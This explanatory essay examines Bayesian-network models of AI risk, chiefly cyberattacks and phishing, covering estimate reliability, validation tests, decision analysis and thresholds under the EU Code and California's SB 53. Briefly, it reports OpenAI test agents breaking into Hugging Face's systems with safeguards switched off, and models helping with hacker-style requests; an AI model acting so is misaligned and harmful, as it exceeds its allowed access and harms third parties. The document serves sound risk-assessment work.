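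The chain is a poor fit if humans lose control gradually, as companies and governments hand over more decisions to many different AIs. No single event starts the process, and each decision changes the incentives for the next. A Bayesian network can't contain a feedback loop like this. Splitting the loop into yearly nodes would fix that, but somebody would then have to estimate how institutions that don't yet exist would respond to one another. A map like MTAIR's suits the problem better because people can use it to compare their assumptions without first agreeing on a probability for each one.

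## How far can the numbers be trusted?

The usual way to judge a forecast is to compare it with what happened. Nobody can do this yet for a catastrophe caused by AI, and SaferAI had not checked its cyber models against records of real attacks when it published them. For now, people can judge these numbers by how they were produced and by tests that catch some kinds of error.

### Guesses that look like measurements

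Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a risk estimate isn't trustworthy just because it is expressed as a probability. People trust risk estimates because most of the ones they meet, such as an insurer's, come from a tested method. They then give the same trust to guesses about AI, which have no such method behind them. In a preface to the essay's October 2026 reissue, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the estimates then in circulation were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

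Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One way is to use past cases, as car insurers do, though an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it chooses. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether people could build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Another way is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with data on past impacts to estimate the risk from asteroids. No such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs a better justification than that before it adopts very burdensome policies, such as restricting the release of open models.

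They object to basing public policy on existential-risk forecasts, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI experts. Their argument therefore applies directly to Carlsmith's 5% and to the extinction-scale forecasts on the AIRO dashboard, but only partly to a ransomware model. That model's figures for ransoms and recovery costs draw on surveys of past victims. Its estimate of the increase due to AI has no such basis and comes mostly from a language model's judgement. An annual loss of "$246 million" is the product of the two, and readers can't tell from that figure that one part has much weaker support.

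A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal recommends examining the routes to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about it. Its writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, yet found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

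This is a good objection to the study, and it also supports drawing a network. "The AI can secretly take over industry" would be a single node with arrows to both outcomes, so anyone estimating the risk would have to use the same probability for it in both routes.

The best reply to the charge of false precision, as noted earlier, is that explicit numbers let people see where they disagree. Suppose one analyst expects an annual loss of $5 million (100 attempts, a 5% success rate and $1 million per success) and another expects $50 million (200 attempts, 20% and $1.25 million). The second analyst's inputs are 2, 4 and 1.25 times the first's, which multiply to the tenfold gap. The success rate accounts for 60% of that gap on a log scale, so they should discuss it first. If they had only called the risk "moderate" and "high", they wouldn't know which input to discuss.

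The reply works only if outsiders can see the reasons behind the numbers. According to *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users*, the assumptions behind most networks are clear only to their developers. The paper proposes recording the evidence for and against each part of a network, along with relevant factors the developers left out.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that writing a number down doesn't justify it. The reply shows that a wrong total, if well documented, can help people find the mistake, but it doesn't show that any of the published totals is accurate.

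### Too many steps and too few routes

Splitting an attack into steps can lower the estimated chance that it succeeds. Suppose an expert would give a whole attack a 30% chance of success. If a modeller splits it into ten steps, the expert's answers have to average about 89% to give the same result. Many people would consider 80% a high probability for a difficult step, but ten steps at 80% give only 11%, so lowering each answer by about a tenth cuts the total by almost two-thirds.

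An expert who estimates the probability of each step in an attack may go too low, because each question makes her think of ways the attack could fail and because she forgets that an attacker who fails with one method can try another. But if an attack needs a step that works half the time, a model that leaves out that step gives a probability twice as high as it should be.

A modeller can test for this error by randomly assigning some experts to estimate the probability of the whole attack and others to estimate its steps. If the product of the step estimates is consistently lower, the wording of the questions is affecting the answer. A simpler test is to ask the same experts about two neighbouring steps, first separately and then as a single event. Estimates of 60% and 70% for the steps would be inconsistent with 55% for both, because their product is 42%.

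Leaving out routes to a disaster also lowers the estimated risk, because the model gives each omitted route a probability of zero. Suppose a network includes one route with a probability of 2% but omits five others at 1% each. If the routes are independent, the true probability of disaster is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁵, or 6.8%, more than three times the network's estimate.

An incident in July 2026 shows how this can happen. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Breakthrough Journal, the agents were using tactics that training had rewarded, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards used in its commercial products. Each of SaferAI's nine cyber models begins with a person or group deciding to attack, so none could have given this event a probability above zero. SaferAI never claimed that the nine models covered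 every kind of attack, but a reader who assumed they did would have missed this one.

Two teams can list routes separately and then estimate how many they have both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team lists 20 routes, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious routes. Modellers can also count how many of the past year's incidents fit a scenario in the model.

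Jackson and colleagues' paper on open problems reports that experts at the 2026 workshop suggested many current methods give only a lower bound on risk. The experts also pointed out that nobody has an objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. The total is a lower bound only if any overestimate of the included routes is no larger than the risk from the omitted ones. A model that covers a tenth of the routes but overestimates their risk twentyfold can give a total that is too high.

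Leaving out how attackers and defenders react can bias the result in either direction. If AI makes an attack very profitable, more criminals will try it. But as losses grow, victims will spend more on defence and fewer easy targets will be left.

Both errors occur, and the published models haven't been through these tests. It would be reasonable to treat a total from a long chain as more likely to be too low than too high, unless the model's builders have compared it with a direct estimate.

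### From a benchmark to a real attack

The cyber models use benchmark scores to predict what criminals will achieve. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a score leaves out whether criminals will adopt the AI at all. That depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy to use and helps them get past defences. (Swanda also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, so the critics and the modellers are not two separate camps.)

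Their main example is phishing. Recorded attacks did not rise as much as one might have expected after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, even though it could write fluent emails cheaply. The FBI's complaint centre reported no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. The count then stayed roughly stable.

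One explanation is that writing emails was always a small part of the work. If it takes 10 of the 100 hours in a phishing operation, an AI that does it instantly lets a gang run only 11% more operations in the same time. Researchers may also have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply.

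Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 requests of the kind a hacker might make during an attack, worded to sound innocent. The AIs agreed to help at least 90% of the time and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55% of the requests. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because this kind of help speeds up known techniques but doesn't make attacks possible on a much larger scale or by complete beginners.

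In principle, the benchmark is only an input, and experts can judge how much it matters in practice. A modeller can also add a node for adoption between the AI's capability and the number of attempts. However, the nine cyber models assume that every attacker makes full use of the AI, so their estimates don't allow for limited adoption.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence about today's AIs. They stop in 2024, and a count of attacks wouldn't show whether more people fell for each one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. Still, the figures show that a large jump in a relevant ability needn't produce a visible jump in crime within a year or so, and a model that assumes immediate adoption will miss that delay.

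### Tests that don't need a disaster

Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, set out checks for networks with little or no data behind them. They developed the checks while building a model of how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. They borrowed seven kinds of validity from psychology, where researchers also have to measure things they can't observe directly. Here is how the seven would apply to a ransomware network:

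| Validity | What a good network would do |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Fit into existing research on ransomware and computer security |
| Face | Look plausible to experts |
| Content | Include every relevant step and outcome, and nothing irrelevant |
| Concurrent | Share parts with related networks, such as "getting in", that behave the same way in both |
| Convergent | Resemble models of similar crimes, such as data theft |
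| Discriminant | Differ from models of unrelated systems |
| Predictive | Behave like real attacks or, without data, like a separately built model |

They recommend checking the arrows, the intervals and the probabilities separately before testing how the whole network behaves. They warn against the common practice of asking experts to approve a model they helped to build, because people rarely disagree with their own judgements. A second group of experts should review the model instead. For the discriminant test, a modeller can mix the real network with altered copies and see whether experts can identify the real one.

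Setting a model's inputs to extreme values is an easy way to find mistakes. If the number of passengers is zero, the airport model should predict with certainty that zero passengers are processed. In a ransomware model, zero gangs should cause zero loss, and a more capable AI should never make an attacker less successful. Estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes broke the second rule, which this test would have caught.

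Pitchforth and Mengersen treat the tests as cumulative evidence, with none decisive alone. The tests can't reveal an error that everybody in a field shares, and a model that repeats the error does better on the convergent test. PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes how to use data to check whether the missing arrows are justified (PNNL 2012). For cyberattacks, that would take records of how far many individual attacks got, including failed ones. Few victims publish such records.

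Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In the small-firm ransomware model, varying the number of gangs across its plausible range moves the baseline loss from a tenth of its central value to four times that value. Halving the share of victims who pay would lower the loss by only 10%, and doubling it would raise the loss by only 20%, because most of the damage is recovery costs. A better count of gangs would therefore improve the loss estimate far more than a better study of ransom negotiation.

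Varying the structure is just as important. In the ten-step example from the section on sampling, linking the doubts about the steps raised the estimated risk sixfold without changing any step's range. An analyst who varied the inputs one at a time would have missed this.

A more thorough test is to have several teams model the same scenario independently. The experts at the workshop expected the field to need several models, and Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 100%. If two models start with equal weights and give the outcome probabilities of 10% and 30%, their new weights are 25% and 75%. Without outcomes, the weights reflect only how much the analyst trusted each model at the start.

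Intermediate predictions can provide outcomes much sooner than a catastrophe would. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. In the biology trial described earlier, 4 of the 77 beginners with AI help completed the workflow. The median superforecaster's prediction of 16% scores 0.061, and the median virologist's 40% scores 0.170. Someone who had predicted the true rate would have scored 0.049. A modeller could use such scores to decide whose estimates to trust for that step. They would say less about whose estimates to trust for the number of people who would attempt an attack.

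### What could losses in 2026 show?

The cyber models came out in December 2025, and AIs have since gone well beyond the "late-2025" level in them. If the models are right, losses should now be higher than they would be without AI. Official loss figures would be a weak test of this, even once the full-year total for 2026 is published.

One reason is that each scenario is a small part of the total. The ransomware model implies about $21 million a year in ransoms without AI and $57 million with late-2025 AI. Total ransom payments in 2024 were an estimated $813 million, so the predicted increase is about 4% of the total, and ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide it. The models don't predict that ransoms would rise in the same proportion for every kind of gang, but if they did, the total would reach about $2.2 billion and the increase would be hard to miss.

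Even if investigators could count the losses from exactly this type of attack, the total would be weak evidence of whether AI had the predicted effect. The model's 90% range for losses with late-2025 AI is $9 million to $1.7 billion. If the range without AI is equally wide on a log scale and 2.4 times lower, the two ranges mostly overlap. An observed loss in the middle of the higher range, on that scale, would raise the probability that AI had the predicted effect from 50% to only 54%.

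Comparing the same records before and after AI became widespread would be a much better test, because the unknown number of gangs would largely cancel out. But other changes over the same period could still mislead. For example, someone looking at the 2023 phishing counts might have concluded that AI reduced phishing, when the drop was likely caused by the closure of the free domain service.

Attributing losses to AI is even harder. Jackson and colleagues note that incident records often show that something happened but not which tools were used. Investigators can rarely tell from a convincing email or working malware whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI companies can look for criminals in their own usage logs, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that they will lose sight of some of this activity if attackers switch to open-weight models. Even proof that a gang used AI doesn't show that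 the attack would have failed without it. Attribution was relatively easy in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI could examine its own agents, but none of the nine models covers that attack.

The 2026 record therefore can't confirm or refute the 2025 estimates, but it could still help correct individual inputs. For example, the model predicts that late-2025 AI raises the share of victims who pay from 30% to 34%, and the companies that help victims recover could check that directly.

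### The precedent of nuclear power

Supporters of risk modelling often compare it with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a nuclear meltdown. People doubted the study from the beginning. According to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, was persuaded to support it but wondered whether it was too soon to attempt it.

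The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its officials wanted to show the public that accidents were very unlikely. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator that replaced it, explains that the data were too limited for reliable calculations. The executive summary of the study itself nevertheless presented very low probabilities with great confidence. Critics attacked it, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

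Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the Reactor Safety Study's method sound and recommended using it more widely, but concluded that the study's error ranges were "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look higher. But it dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once, which probably made the risk look lower. Lewis and colleagues were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

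They found the report too hard to follow for outsiders to check it properly. They also wrote that no fault tree or event tree can be mathematically complete, so the analyst has to show with reasonable assurance that whatever is missing is small.

Lewis agreed in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were. The electricity industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study most likely overstated the risk and, at worst, understated it by less than a factor of four.

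In January 1979 the regulator accepted the criticism and withdrew its support for the executive summary, although it still backed wider use of the method (NRC, 1979). Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect those findings.

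The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, but one accident is much weaker evidence about a probability. Suppose a study puts the chance of a meltdown at one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and one happens within the first 500 years of combined operation. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would be about 5%, so the accident is a reason to doubt the estimate. But one accident in 500 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate between about one in 20,000 and one in 90. With no accident, the same record would have ruled out only rates above about one in 170. Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by operating experience.

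The nuclear precedent is good evidence that a model with unreliable totals can still identify important weaknesses. It gives little reason to expect AI risk estimates to become accurate in the same way, because nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves and had decades to collect records from similar reactors. It also suggests that published ranges are likely to be too narrow. In the ransomware model, human experts sometimes put the increase in risk at more than ten times the simulated experts' figure, and a range calculated from only one group omits that disagreement.

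### What the 2026 workshop left open

The 22 experts who met to discuss AI risk models didn't agree on how detailed a model should be. According to Jackson and colleagues, participants doubted that the available data justify complex models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. But simple, static models miss how attackers and defenders adapt, sometimes within a single attack. A modeller could address this by splitting the network into periods, simulating the individual attackers and defenders, or keeping the model simple and replacing it often. Participants feared that the field has too few people and too little money to replace models often.

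The experts wanted to combine test results, incident records and expert judgement, but there is no agreed way to weight them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that modellers rely on experts partly because existing tests measure the wrong things, in which case better tests might help more than better interviews. It is also unclear whether superforecasters can estimate something as technical as AI's effect on one step of an attack. Language models could possibly replace experts, but a study by Selby and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that the models were inconsistent with each other and biased towards subjects that are common in their training data.

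Validation is the hardest of these problems. Showing that a model is accurate requires comparing it with outcomes, and these models are meant to prevent the outcomes that would allow the comparison. Workshop participants proposed testing parts of a model with randomised trials, and checking whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different people supply the estimates. The second check measures only consistency. If every expert underestimated every factor by half, the ranking would stay the same but the total would be far too low. Participants did not settle how much evidence of this kind would justify using a model.

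Participants put more hope in keeping a list of each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, so that the model's owners notice when an assumption stops being true. They didn't agree on how often to update a model, but most thought owners should update it after events such as the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Both have happened since SaferAI published its cyber models.

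## What decisions can such a network support?

If an AI has a 5.9% chance of causing serious harm, whether a company should release it also depends on how bad the harm would be and how much it would cost to prevent. Modellers can include both factors in a Bayesian network by adding two new kinds of node, which turn it into an influence diagram.

A decision node lists the options somebody chooses between, so it has no probabilities. A value node gives how good or bad each outcome is. An arrow into a decision node means that the person choosing will know the result at the arrow's start beforehand, and an arrow into a value node means that the value depends directly on the event or choice at the arrow's start. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes a procedure that adds a value node to a causal diagram for each variable that contributes value of its own. The total value is the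 sum of these nodes.

In the example network, suppose a company can release its AI or restrict it to a few trusted customers. Serious harm would cost $100 million. Restricting the release would cost $6 million in lost sales and prevent the harm completely. To represent this choice, we add a decision node to the network. An arrow runs from the evaluation node to the decision node, because the company sees the result before it chooses. Another runs from the decision node to the harm node, because the choice affects whether harm occurs.

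### What a test is worth

The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss:

| What the company knows | Probability | Expected loss if it releases | Expected loss if it restricts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | | $5.85 million | $6 million | Release |
| The AI passed | 41% | $9.26 million | $6 million | Restrict |
| The AI failed | 59% | $3.48 million | $6 million | Release |

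Without the test, the company should release the AI and expect to lose $5.85 million. With the test, it should restrict after a pass and release after a failure, for an expected loss of 0.41 × 6 + 0.59 × 3.48, or $4.52 million. The test is therefore worth about $1.3 million, and the company shouldn't pay more than that for it. In general,

value of a test = lowest expected loss without it − average, over its possible results, of the lowest expected loss given the result

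*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in the same way, as the reduction in expected loss when somebody uses a signal optimally. This definition assumes that the result can change the decision, so the test is worth nothing to the company if it would release the AI whatever the result.

A perfect test of capability would be worth $1.95 million, so this one provides about two-thirds of the possible benefit. If capable AIs failed it half the time, as in the earlier example of weak testing, its value would fall to $0.56 million.

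The value of two sources of information is usually not the sum of their separate values. Inspecting the defences alone would be worth $1.75 million, more than the test alone. After that inspection, the test adds only $70,000. If the defences are strong, the company should release the AI whatever the test shows. If they are weak, a failed test makes releasing the AI slightly better than not releasing it ($5.76 million against $6 million).

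### When a small change flips the choice

Without the test, releasing the AI and restricting it are almost equally good options. If the probability that the AI is highly capable were 32% instead of 30%, the expected loss from releasing it would be $6.04 million and the company should restrict it, but nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points.

This is less worrying than it sounds. The choice is fragile because the options have similar expected costs, so a small error in the estimate adds little cost. If the true figure is 32%, wrongly releasing the AI costs only $40,000 on average. But a large error can be expensive. If the true figure is 50%, releasing the AI costs $1.75 million more than restricting it.

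The plan that uses the test is more robust. It remains the best as long as restricting the release costs between $3.48 million and $9.26 million. Below that range the company should restrict whatever the test result, and above it the company should release whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing in either case.

### Safeguards, studies and limits

A company can use the same calculation to choose between safeguards. Suppose it can install a filter that halves the chance of a successful attack, or pay to make every potential victim's defences strong:

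| Safeguard | Chance of serious harm | Reduction in expected harm | Cost | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | | | $5.85 million |
| Filter | 2.9% | $2.93 million | $1 million | $3.93 million |
| Strong defences | 2.2% | $3.65 million | $3 million | $5.20 million |
| Both | 1.1% | $4.75 million | $4 million | $5.10 million |

Strong defences remove more risk than the filter, but the filter is the better purchase. The company shouldn't buy both, because the filter leaves less harm for strong defences to prevent.

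In their paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues note that two models can disagree about the total damage and still agree on which measures help most. They think such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. It is enough for ranking safeguards, but not always for deciding whether to pay for them. If every probability of harm in the table were halved, strong defences would still remove more risk than the filter, but they would no longer be worth $3 million.

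The value of information also shows which unknown is most worth studying. In the example it is capability, at $1.95 million, followed closely by defences. The unknown most worth studying is not necessarily the one that changes the risk estimate most. If restricting the release cost only $2 million, the company should restrict it regardless of what it learned about capability. A study of capability would then be worthless to the company, even though it could move the estimated chance of harm to anywhere between 3% and 12.5%.

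A regulator might instead want to know how close the risk is to a limit, such as an 8% chance of serious harm. With current defences, the example network reaches that limit when the probability of a highly capable AI rises from 30% to 53%. If the share of strong defences fell from 50% to 30%, the network would reach the limit at 36%. A fixed limit on capability would therefore become too loose or too strict whenever defences changed.

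The regulator also has to decide which estimate to compare with the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while lower bounds or rough comparisons may be enough for choosing between safeguards. A lower bound can prove that a risk is above the limit, but not that it is below.

### The Berkeley plan for thresholds

The most detailed plan for using Bayesian networks in this way is the January 2026 thresholds paper by Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It starts with the companies' own cyber thresholds and finds that, besides being vaguely worded and lacking probabilities (see the first section), they focus too much on new and spectacular attacks. For example, one of Meta's thresholds is an AI that can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without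 help. A company watching for that could miss a series of smaller improvements to ordinary attacks that together do more damage.

The thresholds have six elements in common:

- the attacker's level of skill
- new attack strategies
- unknown software flaws
- attacks on infrastructure
- operations with several stages
- full automation of an attack.

Companies set their cyber thresholds differently. Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker and Google DeepMind's to a highly skilled one, while Microsoft's thresholds cover attackers of both low and high skill. Meta starts from harmful outcomes and works back to the abilities they require. When Jackson and colleagues did their analysis, xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on its AI refusing harmful requests, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold.

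Jackson and colleagues propose splitting a threshold into measurable variables, making each one a node with a few possible states, and drawing the arrows using data or expert advice. Test results, incident records, research and expert judgement would supply the probabilities. The final node would give the probability that the risk is, say, "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable", and the network's owners would update it as evidence came in. They could also enter hypothetical developments to see which combinations would cross the threshold, or work backwards from a crossing to its likely causes. By varying one node at a time, they could set intermediate limits on things a developer controls, like the limit on capability in the example above.

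They expect the first networks to be fairly small and to cover only a few critical thresholds. They leave open whether the field should eventually build one large network or several. They also warn that the arrows, as well as the numbers, will need regular review.

### The phishing case

The paper illustrates the plan with a sample threshold. An AI would cross it by changing attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or by causing "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". Jackson and colleagues admit that this wording has some of the faults they criticise in others. They divide the threshold into six kinds of activity, such as finding software flaws and stealing passwords, but develop only social engineering (tricking people), and within that they choose phishing.

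Their nodes include the AI's command of language, how believable the message is, the type of attacker, how often defences detect the message, and how quickly defenders adapt. In one illustration, the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They then collect evidence for the main parts of the problem:

| Part | A finding they cite | Evidence they would use |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Popular AIs could imitate well-known brands' websites and emails without any special tricks to get round their safeguards | Capability tests and attempts to get past filters |
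| Personal targeting | 54% of people clicked on links in AI-written emails, against 12% for traditional phishing | Capability tests and reports on attackers' methods |
| Automation | An AI took an average of 29 seconds to build a basic phishing page | Tests of planning and tool use, and black-market prices |
| Volume | Observed attacks rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025 | Past counts, attackers' access to AI, and uplift studies |
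| Defence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms | Tests of filters, studies of staff training, response times and costs |

These findings don't translate directly into probabilities. The fourfold rise in volume began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't account for all of it. The 29 seconds is an average over the AI's successful attempts, which made up only 31% of the total.

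The findings on clicks and detection are easier to combine, but they don't show how many companies use the detector. People would click on 540 of 1,000 AI-written emails if none were blocked. If every company used the detector, about 28 emails would get through and people would click on 15, assuming these emails are no more or less convincing than the rest. If only half of companies used it, people would click on about 277. A perfect detector would lower that only to 270, so a modeller needs to know how many companies use such a detector far more than how accurate it is. The paper lists the cost and proper use of defences among the evidence still to be collected.

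The review of company thresholds and the first list of variables and evidence for phishing are complete, but the network is still a proposal. The paper shows how some nodes could connect, but it has no probability tables for them, calculates no risk, and doesn't define where "high" becomes "intolerable". Jackson and colleagues say that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Without one, two teams could follow the plan with the same evidence and reach different verdicts on the same AI.

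### Estimating losses or monitoring a limit

SaferAI's researchers also chose Bayesian networks for their cyber models, partly because such networks are easy to extend. The main difference from the Berkeley plan is that SaferAI's models estimate the yearly loss in dollars from one type of attack, while Berkeley's would estimate the probability of crossing a limit.

A company can put an estimate in dollars straight into a value node and weigh it against the cost of a safeguard. It can't do this with a probability that the risk is "intolerable", because that word already includes a judgement about which losses are acceptable. However, a regulator can't decide whether to stop a release from the yearly loss in one scenario alone. Berkeley's design includes defenders as nodes, whereas SaferAI's models hold defences fixed.

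In the open problems paper, Jackson and colleagues recommend different models for different questions. A model for enforcing a threshold should be clearest near the limit, while a model for choosing safeguards must accurately represent how each safeguard reduces harm. SaferAI's approach is closer to practical use because its models contain numbers. The two approaches could be combined by feeding the losses from several scenarios into a node for whether the total exceeds a limit.

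### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies can comply by following the Code of Practice or, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), in another way they choose. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

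The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists the commitments a company makes by signing the safety chapter. The company agrees to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, then model and estimate the risk. The estimate must cover both likelihood and severity, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The company also agrees to specify its own criteria for acceptable risk and to use them when deciding whether to proceed.

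Companies could use a Bayesian network to model risk under the Code, but the Code doesn't single it out. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), recognises that companies will often need methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues report that the Code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modelling and that experts don't agree on what it is.

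California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines the harm more precisely. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's advanced AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the AI does one of three things:

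1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. escapes the control of its developer or user.

A network built for SB 53 would need nodes for the loss from a single incident and for how much oversight people kept. SaferAI's ransomware model instead adds up a year of separate attacks that cost about $815,000 each, and even 1,300 of them, worth over $1 billion together, would not be a single incident. Human criminals also direct the attacks, so most of them probably don't meet the law's condition that there was no meaningful oversight. That condition may be hard to judge when AI does most of the work. According to Jackson and colleagues' thresholds paper, Anthropic reported in November 2025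 a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

The law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. These provisions don't require a probability or a numerical limit, so a company can comply with a threshold written entirely in words. Jackson and colleagues go beyond the law's text when they describe it as requiring "measurable" thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

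### Who uses these networks, and who sets the limit

Jackson and colleagues hope that developers will one day use Bayesian networks to make precise claims about risk that others can check before a model is released. Neither of their papers names a developer, regulator or insurer that has used one to make a real decision about AI, though a company could be doing so privately. The later paper, from September 2026, describes only research proposals.

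Insurers could use such estimates to set premiums. If an AI incident would cost $1 billion, the annual premium would need to be at least $1 million at a yearly probability of 0.1%, and at least $10 million at 1%. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that insurers price severe AI risks, as the US government already requires them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

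If a company's estimate affects whether it may release a product, the company has a reason to make the estimate low. Some participants at the 2026 workshop wanted developers to build the first version of a risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it with their own information. They also thought no organisation should advise a developer and later audit its model. Jackson and colleagues add that thresholds fixed in advance will probably require simpler models, which different people can run with the same result.

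Even a perfectly accurate network can't determine how much risk is acceptable. In the example, the company restricts the AI after a pass because it counts the full $100 million of harm. If victims bore 80% of that cost and the company counted only its own share, the probabilities would stay the same, but its expected loss from releasing the AI after a pass would be $1.85 million. That is less than the $6 million cost of restricting it, so the company would release the AI whatever the test showed.

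Jackson and colleagues call choosing an intolerable level of risk a societal problem rather than a statistical one. Most people exposed to AI-enabled crime haven't agreed to the risk, and public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit and the manufacturer must meet it. Companies that follow the EU Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and SB 53 leaves companies to define their own thresholds.
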